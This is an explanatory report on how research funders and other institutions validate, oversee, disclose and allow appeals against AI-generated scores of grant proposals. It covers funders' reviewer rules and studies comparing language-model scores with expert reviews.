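# Reviewing, validating and contesting AI-generated assessments that affect funding and reputation

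## How an AI-generated score turns into a decision about a person or a project

An AI-generated assessment is a score, rating, label or written judgement that a machine-learning system produces about a person, an organisation or a piece of work. Such a system learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Research funders use these assessments to sort grant proposals, and lenders use them to decide who may borrow. Universities use software to check students' essays for AI-written text, publishers use similar software to look for errors in papers, and government agencies score people and projects that depend on public money. Someone who gets a bad result can lose a grant or their reputation. Institutions try to control the assessments by testing the scores, having people review them, and letting the person assessed challenge them.

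The steps are similar in all these settings, so one imagined grant proposal can illustrate them. A marine biologist at a small university asks a foundation for money to monitor coral reefs by sound, a method that few people in her field use. Normally, experts would review the proposal, she would answer their comments, and a panel would score it and rank it against the others. UKRI's *How we make decisions* describes roughly this procedure at the UK's national research funder. But the imagined foundation has 1,000 proposals this year and enough reviewers for 600. It therefore adds a screening step, also called triage, before full review. An AI system scores every proposal, and the foundation removes the 400 with the lowest scores.

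### Why funders want a score

There is a shortage of reviewers. The Research on Research Institute reports in *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* that applications to 12 of its partner funders in six countries rose 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 were 57% above the 2022 level on average. Increases ranged from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who made the count, think generative AI explains a good part of the rise, which began soon after the launch of ChatGPT. But they concede that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" what AI has contributed, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Funders are also under pressure to go faster. UKRI has pledged to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031,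 partly through automation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

In Rees and Wilsdon's analysis, 20% of applications fell below the quality threshold for further consideration in 2018, but only 5% did in 2025. At the 2025 rate, about 50 of the foundation's 1,000 proposals would fall below the threshold. To remove 400, the foundation has to reject about 350 that meet it, and separating those from the 600 it keeps requires much finer distinctions than rejecting weak proposals.

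### Building and testing the system

The foundation can train a model on past proposals and their outcomes, so that the model learns which topics and wordings were associated with success. Alternatively, the foundation can give a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, each proposal and the funding criteria, and ask for a rating.

A filter trained on past decisions could disadvantage the biologist. In *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) discuss a very similar filter and warn that it may favour conventional topics over new ideas, or count against researchers because of their background. They recommend diverse training data that leave out applicants' characteristics, regular audits for bias, and using the tool to support decisions rather than as an automatic filter. Leaving out characteristics only partly helps,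 because the text of a proposal can still reveal an applicant's institution or first language. Language models may also give the same proposal a different score on a second run. Newman-Griffis and colleagues consider repeatable systems better suited to final funding decisions.

Validation means testing, before and during use, whether a score measures what the institution needs to know for its decision. The usual first test is to score past proposals that were left out of the model's training data and compare the scores with the panels' decisions. Newman-Griffis and colleagues add a pilot on a small set of cases and a comparison with human assessments in realistic conditions, to check that the system does not unfairly disadvantage important but less conventional research. After launch, staff should periodically assess a sample of cases without the AI and compare the results, because a model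 built for biomedical proposals may by then be scoring social science.

All of these tests need a standard for comparison, usually the judgement of earlier reviewers. Agreement with past panels shows only that a model can imitate them. If those panels undervalued acoustic methods, a model that also undervalues them will do well on the test, and the biologist's low score will look correct.

### The threshold

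A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. Here the foundation sets it at 50 out of 100, so the biologist's proposal, which scored 48, falls below it. The foundation chose 50 because that leaves 600 proposals, the number its reviewers have time to read. The choice wasn't based on where proposals stop being worth funding.

If full review would have accepted her proposal, its removal is a false rejection. Suppose that full review of all 1,000 proposals would have funded 100, and that the system removed 400 proposals, including eight of those 100. The foundation can truthfully report that 98% of these rejections (392 of 400) were correct, but screening also lost 8% of the proposals worth funding. The 98% figure is high mainly because most proposals would fail anyway. A lottery that removed 400 proposals at random would lose about 40 of the 100 good ones, yet about 90% of its rejections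 would still be correct.

In practice the foundation does not know that the number is eight, because nobody reviews the proposals that the system removed. It can estimate the number by sending a random sample of them through full review, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. This takes reviewer time that the foundation was trying to save, and a small sample provides only weak evidence. A sample of 100 would contain two of the eight on average, and about one time in ten it would contain none.

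### The person who checks

Most institutions answer worries about false rejection by saying that a person is involved, but the person's role varies. With a human in the loop, a person judges each affected case before the AI output takes effect. For example, a programme officer looks at each of the 400 proposals before any letter goes out. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can step in, but does not judge each case. The officer might watch a dashboard and pull out proposals that look odd. With humans out of the loop, the system's scores determine the rejections without human intervention.

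The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a poor guide to the quality of the check. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role: someone in the loop is necessary for producing any decision, while someone on the loop can prevent, change or override decisions that the system produces by default. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) builds on this distinction and concludes that a person who must approve every output, and does so as a matter of routine, provides no oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes control in the loop as the strongest and slowest arrangement, but one that decays into rubber-stamping when there are many cases, while control on the loop depends on vigilance, which fades. If the foundation gives one officer two working weeks to review the 400 proposals, the officer has twelve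 minutes for each.

Besides being rushed, the officer may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments have found this bias in trained professionals as well as novices. The officer sees the score of 48 before she reads the first page. She may also doubt that she knows enough about reef acoustics to disagree, or worry about having to explain herself if she rescues the proposal and the project does badly.

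Meaningful human involvement therefore means more than a person's presence. It is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. The Polish employment service shows what happens when these are missing. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got, and its advisers had the formal power to override the result. As EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recounts, they also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.)

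Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, human involvement must also come before the institution applies the decision, while the decision can still change. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Having helped to design the system is not enough either.

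A reviewer can also check some applicants properly and barely look at others in the same round. The ICO found this among employers who use automated recruitment tools, most of whom believed the tools only supported human decisions. In the case study in its *Meaningful human involvement*, the software marks candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager is trained to review all the scores. The manager reads the green candidates and some of the amber ones properly, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicked the button. A grant officer with 400 low scores is in the same position, and the low-scoring applicants, who most need a second look, are the least likely to get it.

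The practical safeguards in EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) include a maximum workload per shift, a record of every override, and two independent overseers for decisions with serious consequences, such as withdrawing someone's funds. It also suggests planting known errors among the cases to see whether staff catch them. These are worth including because override records alone can't show whether an officer who never overrides the system is using an excellent system or not reading the cases.

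### Telling the applicant

Once the officer has approved the list, the score of 48 becomes a rejection. How much the biologist learns about it depends on notice, which means telling the person assessed that the institution used AI, what the AI produced and what followed. If the letter says only that her proposal "was not competitive", she may think that experts read it and disliked it. She may then drop the method, or spend months rewriting the proposal to satisfy experts who never read it.

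A good notice explains the decision in the individual case. Where UK law counts a decision as solely automated and significant, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) asks for an explanation of the actual outcome, including the factors that contributed to it and whether data from another organisation played a part. Repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. The biologist would need to be told the score, the threshold, which features of the proposal lowered the score, and how to challenge the result. Effects on reputation, as well as on money, can bring a decision within these rules, because the regulator's list of things to consider includes automated scores that influence someone's professional standing.

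### Challenging the result

Contestation is any way the person assessed can challenge the assessment, from a written reply to a lawsuit. An appeal is a formal challenge in which someone with the power to change the result decides again. Redress is what the institution does to put things right after a successful challenge, such as holding a new review, issuing a correction or restoring money.

Grant applicants often have few rights of appeal even when people make every judgement. UKRI treats its funding decisions as final but takes complaints about failures to follow procedure, according to its *Make a complaint* page. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has similar rules. EIT Manufacturing's *Appeal and redress procedure* (2022) says an applicant may ask for a review of how the evaluators applied the procedure, but not of the proposal's merits.

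A complaint about an AI score can fall on either side of this division, depending on how it is argued. If the biologist argues that the system misjudged her method, the foundation can answer that she is disputing merit, which the rules don't allow. If she argues that the call for proposals promised expert review and no expert read her proposal, she has a complaint about procedure, and probably a good one. But she can only make that complaint if someone has told her how the foundation reached its decision.

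If an applicant gets a second review, its quality matters as much as that of the first. Under the ICO's draft, a qualified reviewer who can change the outcome should consider the original facts and any new evidence the applicant sends. The organisation has one month to act on the request, or up to three in complex cases, which is a long time in a grant round. In a case handled by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission had annulled the evaluation of a single project proposal. The responsible agency arranged a new evaluation of that proposal alone, and the money went to the two projects originally selected. Funders can reduce the risk of a review coming too late to affect funding by settling appeals before they commit the budget. Ireland's Health Research Board hears appeals from applicants who think they were treated unfairly at the eligibility, shortlisting or funding stage, and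 it sets deadlines so that a successful appellant can rejoin the process (HRB, 2026).

Challenges also provide evidence about the system. The ICO notes that if reviewers regularly reverse decisions when people object, the system may be faulty. A lack of challenges does not show that the system is accurate, because applicants may not have known there was anything to challenge.

### Three questions that come apart

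Institutions often answer one of three separate questions as if that settled the other two: whether the score is accurate, whether the human check is real, and whether the procedure is fair to the person assessed. Changing a few details of the imagined foundation shows how the questions differ.

Suppose the system rejects hardly any proposals that a panel would have funded. The officer approves all 400 rejections in an afternoon without opening a file, and the letters mention neither AI nor any way to object. The score is accurate, but the officer's check is a formality, and the few applicants whom the system wrongly rejects have no remedy.

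Suppose instead that the score is poor and mostly rewards fluent English, but officers read each of the 400 proposals in full and have the authority to restore any of them. They restore dozens. Their review is a real check, but it compensates for a tool that the foundation should not be using. In the view of the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not be used until it is fixed. Applicants also learn no more from their letters than before, and those whom the officers misjudge have no way to contest the decision.

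In another version of the case, the foundation still uses the poor score and the officer still approves everything, but the letters are different. Each one gives the score and the reasons for it, and offers a new review by an independent panel before the foundation spends the money. The biologist appeals and gets the expert review she expected in the first place. The procedure has treated her fairly, though she had to do extra work, and other applicants with equally good proposals who accepted the score of 48 still miss out on funding.

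## What research funders let AI do in judging proposals

The biologist had a good complaint because the foundation had promised her expert review and then let software reject her proposal. Real funders make similar promises in their rules on AI. The earliest rules were mostly for outside reviewers, because funders did not want them pasting confidential proposals into ChatGPT. Rules for funders' own staff came later and are looser.

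### The European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC) awards EU grants for basic research, and panels of scientists choose the winners. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (23 March 2026), its guidelines for panel members and remote reviewers, explains the ERC's reasoning more fully than most funders explain theirs. Reviewers may not give an AI system the task of understanding or evaluating a proposal (the principle of non-delegation), or send any part of a proposal to an outside AI system such as ChatGPT (the principle of confidentiality).

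A reviewer can break either principle while respecting the other. If she runs a language model on her own computer, the proposal never leaves the machine, but she still isn't allowed to ask the model for a summary to save time. The ERC regards understanding the whole proposal as a core part of the reviewer's job, and a reviewer who relies on a summary isn't evaluating the work as the applicant described it. A summary of the reef proposal might reduce two pages on distinguishing fish calls from boat noise to "uses acoustic methods", and the reviewer would then mark down the biologist for vagueness that the model had introduced.

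The ERC also forbids reviewers from using AI to write a first draft of a review, even if they rewrite it afterwards, or to judge a proposal's methods or novelty. Reviewers may use AI to search for information on the topic, correct their grammar and translate their review, as long as they disclose nothing confidential. They may also use a secure tool to expand their bullet points into paragraphs if the text adds no new judgements, though the ERC prefers the bullet points.

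Reviewers may upload a proposal to a system run by their university if the contract bars the provider from storing it, and rules out its use for training and unauthorised access. But they are still not allowed to delegate the assessment to the system, so it can do little with the proposal. It could perhaps check whether the bibliography is up to date, since the ERC objects to using an outside tool for that on grounds of confidentiality.

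Reviewers commonly use AI to summarise a proposal they have already read in full, so they can refresh their memory before the panel meets, and it is unclear whether this is allowed. The general principle seems to forbid it, because the AI would still be doing some of the understanding. But the ERC's example of a forbidden summary is one that a reviewer uses "to avoid reading it in full", and that reason hardly applies to someone who has read the whole proposal.

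### UKRI and the other UK funders

UKRI's rules for reviewers have almost the same effect. Under its 2024 policy, *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, reviewers and panellists may use generative AI only to refine their language. They may not enter any part of an application into an AI tool, or use AI to understand, summarise or evaluate it, because UKRI chooses assessors for their expertise and values their individual perspectives. UKRI also tells assessors not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI, which protects applicants from guesses based on their writing. It can bar anyone found to have committed misconduct with AI during assessment from reviewing for it or applying to it, for any period.

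The policy's section on UKRI's own responsibilities covers guidance and misconduct, but leaves open what UKRI's staff may do with AI. A joint statement by UK funders partly fills this gap. The Research Funders Policy Group, which brings together public and charitable funders, first agreed the statement in September 2023 and revised it in June 2026. The revised *Funders joint statement* still bars reviewers from putting confidential applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews. It adds that the group's members do not use generative AI "to make funding decisions", but may use secure, business-grade tools "to process funding applications".

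"Process" could mean checking that a budget form is complete or sorting proposals by how likely they are to succeed. There is a reasonable case for the first. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), an evidence review with lessons for UKRI, counts the administrative stages of proposal assessment among the areas where the evidence for AI is relatively strong. Wellcome, the medical research charity and a signatory of the joint statement, distinguishes the two more clearly in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*. Its staff may use secure tools to check whether an application is eligible or fits a scheme's remit, but not to assess quality or help with funding decisions.

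UKRI may soon go further. In September 2026 it announced eight measures to speed up assessment and adapt it to AI, starting in October. Several aim to reduce the number of applications or the work of reviewing them. UKRI will limit applications where it expects many, make fewer but larger awards for government priorities, and use distributed peer review more, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. It will also interview applicants for some higher-risk awards, give programme directors more freedom over methods, and try out weighted criteria.

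Limits on how many applications each university may submit can remove proposals before UKRI's assessment rules apply, because the university has to choose among its own researchers. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, cites an earlier review of peer review which warned that this could add bias and weaken decisions, partly because universities may have less experience of selection.

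The other two measures concern screening directly. UKRI will test an initial triage by its own staff, who may reject applications without sending them to outside reviewers (desk rejection). It will also explore AI-assisted assessment, beginning with a trial that compares an AI system's assessments of past applications with the decisions UKRI made.

A retrospective trial is a safe way to start, because the applicants already have their results. But like any test against earlier panels, it measures agreement with past decisions. If the AI and the panel disagree about a rejected proposal, nobody can find out how the project would have gone. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) reports that in one such comparison, on UK applications, agreement was too weak for AI to replace the final panel. UKRI has also funded work on the policy question, including a study by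 Mike Thelwall and colleagues of AI in desk rejection, as a reviewer and as a "meta-reviewer" (*Data for Metascience Successful Projects*, 2025).

UKRI has a better test for staff triage. In its *Desk rejection shadow experiment*, staff score applications early but reject none, and UKRI compares their scores with those of external reviewers. The imagined foundation could only estimate its false rejections by sampling the proposals it had removed. A shadow experiment shows directly which proposals staff would have removed but reviewers rated highly, without harming applicants. The same design would work for an AI screen.

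UKRI has promised to maintain "the centrality of human judgment to funding decisions" throughout these changes. Desk rejection by staff would keep that promise, since a person makes the decision. But the biologist expected someone who knows her field to read her proposal, and desk rejection would not give her that.

### The US agencies

In June 2023, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, banned its reviewers from using generative AI. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) covers analysing proposals and writing critiques, and also applies to members of the agency's advisory councils. NIH argues that using AI tools threatens confidentiality, because a reviewer has to enter detailed information to get a useful critique and nobody can guarantee where that information goes or who will see it. NIH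 may make an exception for accessibility technology if the reviewer tells the responsible official beforehand. NIH (2026) repeated the ban in May.

Confidentiality doesn't justify banning every AI model from peer review. STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* reports scientists' point on NIH's blog that some models work offline and disclose nothing. The ERC's non-delegation principle is a reason to forbid even those, so its ban would still be justified if every reviewer had a perfectly secure model.

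NIH also differs from UKRI on applicants' use of AI. UKRI tells its assessors not to guess whether applicants used it, while NIH will not consider a proposal that AI has substantially developed and may refer suspected misconduct to the health department's research integrity office. If NIH decides that AI wrote an application, the applicant can therefore lose both the grant and her reputation.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of US science, based its rule only on confidentiality. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) prohibits reviewers from uploading proposals or review information to "non-approved" generative AI tools, because the agency considers anything entered into a tool outside its firewall to be effectively public. The rule would allow the use of an approved tool, but according to FedScoop, the tools NSF had approved by December 2023 were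 only for use with public information.

Some reviewers appear to have been unsure what this meant, or to have ignored it. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) describes an allegation that a reviewer had used generative AI to write reviews for a panel. The office advised NSF to clarify which uses of AI were acceptable and closed the case without further action. It did the same in two other cases, one involving a reviewer who had reportedly admitted using AI and the other an alleged AI-written review for a graduate fellowship panel. The memoranda mention no new review for the applicants. Since December 2025 NSF's definition of research misconduct has expressly covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools, including in reviews, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*.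 The definition would still not cover a lazy AI-written review that invents and copies nothing.

NSF asks much less restraint of its staff. After a 43-day government shutdown and deep staff cuts, NSF (2025) sent staff a memo on 1 December about clearing the backlog. It said programme officers, who run the competitions, should "maximize their use of available automated merit review tools", especially those that identify proposals to return without review. NSF also cut the usual minimum number of reviews from three to two, and announced that panellists would no longer be able to ask to discuss a proposal that an officer had triaged out. This removes one way to rescue a wrongly screened proposal.

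Some of those tools may be simple software. NSF's public list of its AI uses, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy*, includes a "resubmit checker" that finds similar past proposals and scores the similarity, partly to help decide whether to return a proposal because the applicant has not revised it enough. The list, updated in the same month as the memo, marks the checker as "pre-deployment", so it is unclear whether officers were already using it.

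In December 2025, NIH ordered its staff to scan current and new grants with a "computational text analysis tool" for terms that might show a mismatch with the agency's priorities, according to an Inside Higher Ed article reposted by Colleges4Us (2025). Such a tool can be a plain keyword search with no machine learning, but it can still delay a grant. The ban on AI in peer review doesn't apply, because the staff using the tool are not peer reviewers.

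### Advice for funders that use AI themselves

Funders that want to run AI tools responsibly need guidance beyond a ban on reviewers' chatbots, and the handbook *Funding by Algorithm* was written to provide it. Newman-Griffis and colleagues produced it after two years of work with 13 funders, including UKRI and Wellcome, and they stress that the title is not a call for automated funding decisions. Only one of its five case studies, on the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, covers scoring proposals before review. The others cover uses such as matching reviewers to proposals and assessing the effects of finished research.

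Under the handbook, funders should choose how much human involvement each use needs, document the system, give people a way to report errors, and be able to explain results. For NSF's resubmission checker, for example, the degree of human involvement should depend on what the program officer does with the output. A quick look is enough if she uses the list of similar proposals only to find old reviews, but she needs to compare the two texts herself if she uses it to return a proposal without review.

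Documentation would cover the version of the tool, the similarity score and the officer's reasons. Newman-Griffis and colleagues define an AI system as including the people, data and processes around the software, so a technical description of the model would be incomplete. Officers also need a way to report errors. One may notice that two proposals match only in their standard description of a laboratory, and unless she can tell someone who maintains the tool, her colleagues will go on returning proposals for the same bad reason. The applicant needs an explanation that tells her which earlier proposal the officer had in mind and what she should have changed, because a similarity score of 0.9 would be of little use to her.

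All of this is advice, and a funder that ignores it breaks no rule.

### A reviewer who asks for objections

Suppose a reviewer reads the whole reef proposal, writes down her opinion, and then gives the proposal to a secure model and asks for the strongest objections she has missed. Suppose also that staff at another funder use AI to decide the order in which they read incoming proposals. The funders' rules treat these two uses differently.

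| Funder | Reviewer asks a secure model for objections | Staff use AI to order the reading queue |
|---|---|---|
| ERC | Forbidden | Not covered by the reviewer guidelines |
| UKRI | Forbidden | Probably allowed as "processing" under the joint statement |
| Wellcome | Forbidden | Allowed by eligibility or remit, but not by quality |
| NIH | Forbidden | Not covered by the reviewer ban |
| NSF | Depends on whether NSF has approved the tool | Consistent with the 2025 staff memo |

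The ERC does not let reviewers use AI to check whether a review is missing important points, because deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's judgement. The ban is hardest to defend when the reviewer has already read the proposal and reached a view, since she isn't handing over the job. Jake Michaelson, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of Iowa, called NIH's ban a "technophobic retreat", as STM Publishing News reports. He argued that reviewers could use AI to find what they had overlooked and to assess work outside their own field. Few reviewers know reef acoustics, so the biologist might well benefit from such a check.

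The better argument for the ban is that reviewers who use the same model may make the same errors. Funders ask several people to review a proposal because their errors are partly independent. If three reviewers put the same question to the same model, all three may raise the same objection, and the panel will mistake it for agreement among experts. This can happen even if each of them reads carefully and works in good faith.

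Reviewers can also get much of the same help within the rules. Both the ERC and Wellcome let them use AI to look up existing knowledge on a topic, so the reviewer can ask about the known weaknesses of acoustic reef monitoring without entering anything from the proposal. She then has to work out for herself whether those weaknesses apply. This limit is easy to cross, since a sufficiently detailed question about the method would describe the proposal. On balance the ban seems defensible, but some reviews will contain mistakes that checking with a model would have caught.

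It is also hard to enforce, because a funder can't see what a reviewer types on her own computer. The Australian Research Council at least asks assessors about their use of AI, and rules from 2026, described in Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*, require them to answer truthfully.

### Staff who order the reading queue

Using AI to order a queue of proposals removes none of them, but it can still do harm, depending on what the order reflects and whether staff reach the end. Grouping proposals by topic, so that one officer reads all the marine biology together, is little more than filing, but putting the most promising proposals first means the system has assessed their quality.

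Suppose staff work through 1,000 proposals in that second order and have time to read 600 properly. The last 400 are then treated roughly as if they had fallen below a threshold, although nobody set one. Even if staff open every file, they know the system rated the proposals near the bottom poorly, and automation bias may lead them to agree. The joint statement's ban on using AI "to make funding decisions" doesn't clearly prevent this, because a person still makes each decision. Wellcome's rule does, because it forbids staff to assess quality with AI at all. The risk grows when staff can also reject the proposals they read, an arrangement UKRI is now testing without AI. The CRANE call is the extreme case, in which a funder rejected half the proposals before a person had read them.

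A funder that wants a ranked queue can check whether the ranking influences its staff. It can shuffle a random share of the proposals, hide the scores, and see whether staff reject low-ranked proposals less often when they don't know the rank. If they do, the queue is helping to screen out proposals, and the funder should validate it as a screening tool.

### What applicants can do with these rules

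None of these AI rules gives an applicant the right to learn that AI played a part in judging her proposal, or to get a new review if it did. The ERC's guidelines and the original NIH and NSF notices set out what reviewers must not do. UKRI's penalties apply to the reviewer who broke the rules and do nothing for the applicant. Wellcome promises to investigate concerns about misuse of AI but does not commit to any particular remedy. The Australian Research Council comes closest to offering redress, because it may, at its discretion, remove an assessment if it suspects that the assessor used AI improperly.

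A ban on reviewers using AI can still help an applicant indirectly. A reviewer who had ChatGPT evaluate a UKRI proposal has broken a written rule, which gives the applicant grounds for a complaint about procedure, but this is hard to prove. NIH applicants receive their assigned reviewers' written critiques, as NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) explains, so they might notice an invented reference or a criticism of an experiment they never proposed. Either would justify asking the agency about it, though human reviewers make such mistakes too.

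When staff use AI and then return a proposal without review, the applicant has no critique to examine. She also cannot object that AI use was banned, because the rules on AI in peer review do not apply to staff.

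## Checking AI grant scores against expert reviewers

A funder that lets staff return proposals based on an AI score needs to know how often they would return a good one. The usual test compares AI scores with past expert reviews, but outside researchers have rarely been able to run it because funders keep rejected proposals and their reviews confidential. UKRI gave researchers access to some of its files, and in September 2026 Mike Thelwall, Oluwaremilekun Yusuf and colleagues published *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, the first such study of recent, general research grants.

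### The UK study

The study covered 2,267 applications to four open calls from 2023. Two UKRI bodies, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), ran two calls each. The researchers had to work inside a secure system with no internet connection, so they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. The largest had 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that roughly indicate its size. All six models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for much larger commercial models.

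Each model read the "vision" and "approach" sections of an application, which explain what the applicants want to do and how. Human reviewers also saw the sections on the team, the costs and the ethics. The researchers gave the models UKRI's published criteria and asked for a score from 1 to 6. They combined a short and a long version of the instructions with five wordings of the request, then averaged the ten scores for each application. The two slower models, DeepSeek and Qwen, got only the long version. Averaging reduces the variation between runs and distinguishes borderline cases, since four scores of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, slightly better than a 4.

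Even after averaging, the AI scores could not be used as marks. On one EPSRC call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The largest Gemma model's scores averaged 4.70, with a standard deviation of only 0.29, so nearly all of them lay between about 4.1 and 5.3. A funder that rejected everything below 4 would have rejected almost nothing. The researchers therefore used the scores only to rank the applications.

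A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if the AI and the experts put the applications in exactly the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The largest Gemma model did best, with these averages across the four calls:

| Rank correlation between | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| AI and the average expert score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
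| AI and one expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One expert and another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The AI agreed with individual reviewers slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.19 compared with 0.24). Its higher figure of 0.26 measures agreement with an average of several reviewers, which is easier to agree with than a single reviewer because individual quirks partly cancel out. Comparing 0.26 with 0.24 would therefore wrongly suggest that the AI did better than a human reviewer.

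The AI was much further behind the panel members. In the first ESRC call, its correlation with two of the three sets of panel scores was practically zero. Part of the gap may come from the procedure. Panel members read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, which probably brings their scores closer together, and the AI did not see this material. Panels also score only shortlisted applications, which are harder to tell apart.

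Yusuf and colleagues also report that, given two applications, the AI would pick the one reviewers scored higher between 57% and 61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% by chance.

### What a threshold would remove

A correlation doesn't tell a funder how many good proposals it would lose. That also depends on how many it removes, and a simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that AI and expert scores both follow a bell curve and have a joint normal distribution with correlation r. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then

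AI score = r × expert score + √(1 − r²) × chance,

where "chance" is a random number from a standard bell curve. Take a proposal that experts rank above 95% of the others, which puts it 1.64 standard deviations above average. With r = 0.26, its expected AI score is only 0.43 above average, while chance moves the score up or down by about 0.97. It therefore ends up in the AI's bottom half about a third of the time. Repeating the calculation for every proposal in the experts' top tenth gives these losses:

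| The funder rejects the AI's | Share of experts' top tenth lost if r = 0 | r = 0.26 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Lowest 40% | 40% | 23% | 10% |
| Lowest half | 50% | 32% | 16% |

The imagined foundation from the first section removed 400 of its 1,000 proposals and lost eight of the 100 it would have funded. With a correlation of 0.26, it would have lost about 23. To lose only eight, it would need a correlation of about 0.55.

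These figures don't describe any actual funder's tool. They are based on the assumptions that the proposals experts rank in the top tenth are the ones worth funding, and that the AI ranks strong proposals as accurately as weak ones. The calculation also uses the study's rank correlation as if it were an ordinary correlation, but the exact conversion only changes the result from 32% to 31%.

The second assumption could make the estimates too pessimistic. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. If an AI also recognises hopeless proposals more reliably than it ranks the rest, the loss from rejecting its lowest tenth would be less than 4%, although few reviewers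 would notice the time saved.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated screening methods with a committee's real decisions on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. The committee had sent 323 of the proposals on to expert review. A language model, combined with some fixed exclusion rules, judged whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme's priorities. It would have rejected 175 of the 323, more than half. A much simpler method, which looked for keywords that people had chosen for the programme, would have rejected 68.

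Some of that difference arises because the language model rejected more proposals overall, 715 against 589 for the keywords. Its overall accuracy of 72% is as misleading as the imagined foundation's 98%, since rejecting all 959 proposals would have been 66% accurate. The test assessed whether proposals fitted a programme, not their scientific quality, so it can't settle how well language models judge proposals.

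### Would a larger model do better?

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, scientists apply for time on instruments that study materials with neutrons. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, compare every pair of past proposals within a round. They then ranked the proposals by their wins and losses. The correlation with the human ranking ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds and centred on about 0.6, far above the UK result.

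The model is only one of several differences between the Oak Ridge and ESRC tests. The Oak Ridge proposals are short and ask for time on the same instrument, so they are easier to compare than a sociology project and a study of childhood poverty in the same ESRC call. Comparing proposals in pairs may also work better than asking for marks. The researchers also broke ties in the human ranking with the AI's score, and ties in the AI's ranking with the human score, which raises the correlation. A funder couldn't assume that a larger model would give it a correlation of 0.6, and would have to repeat the test on its own proposals.

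### Expert scores as the standard

Judging AI scores by any of these correlations assumes that the experts are right, although experts disagree a great deal. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Depending on the funder, only 18% to 29% of the variation in individual scores reflected differences between applications. The rest came from which reviewers an application happened to get and how they read it. To reach the usual standard for good reliability, a funder would need to average the scores of 8 to 14 reviewers per application, and these funders typically had three to five.

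This noise makes any AI look worse than it is, because even a perfect judge of quality would correlate poorly with a noisy score. A rough correction assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, one reviewer's scores would correlate with the average of a very large group at √0.24, or about 0.49. The corresponding figure for the AI in the UK study is 0.19 divided by 0.49, or just under 0.4. The AI's scores are therefore closer to the reviewers' common opinion than the raw correlation of 0.19 implies, though still not as close as a single reviewer's.

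The correction deals only with random errors. Averaging more reviewers' scores does not remove a prejudice that most of them share. In the best-known example, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed in 1997 that women applying for Swedish Medical Research Council fellowships in the 1990s had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. An AI whose scores perfectly matched those reviewers' scores would have discriminated against women equally.

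In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several open-weight models score 142 of these applications, all from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the expert scores. In the 26 cases where two panels had scored the same application, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62. The best model result, 0.33, came from giving Gemma only the title and summary. It did no better with the full text, so it was hardly evaluating the methods. Sandström and Thelwall call its scores pattern-based guesses, and one likely pattern is that some topics and methods are more popular with reviewers than others.

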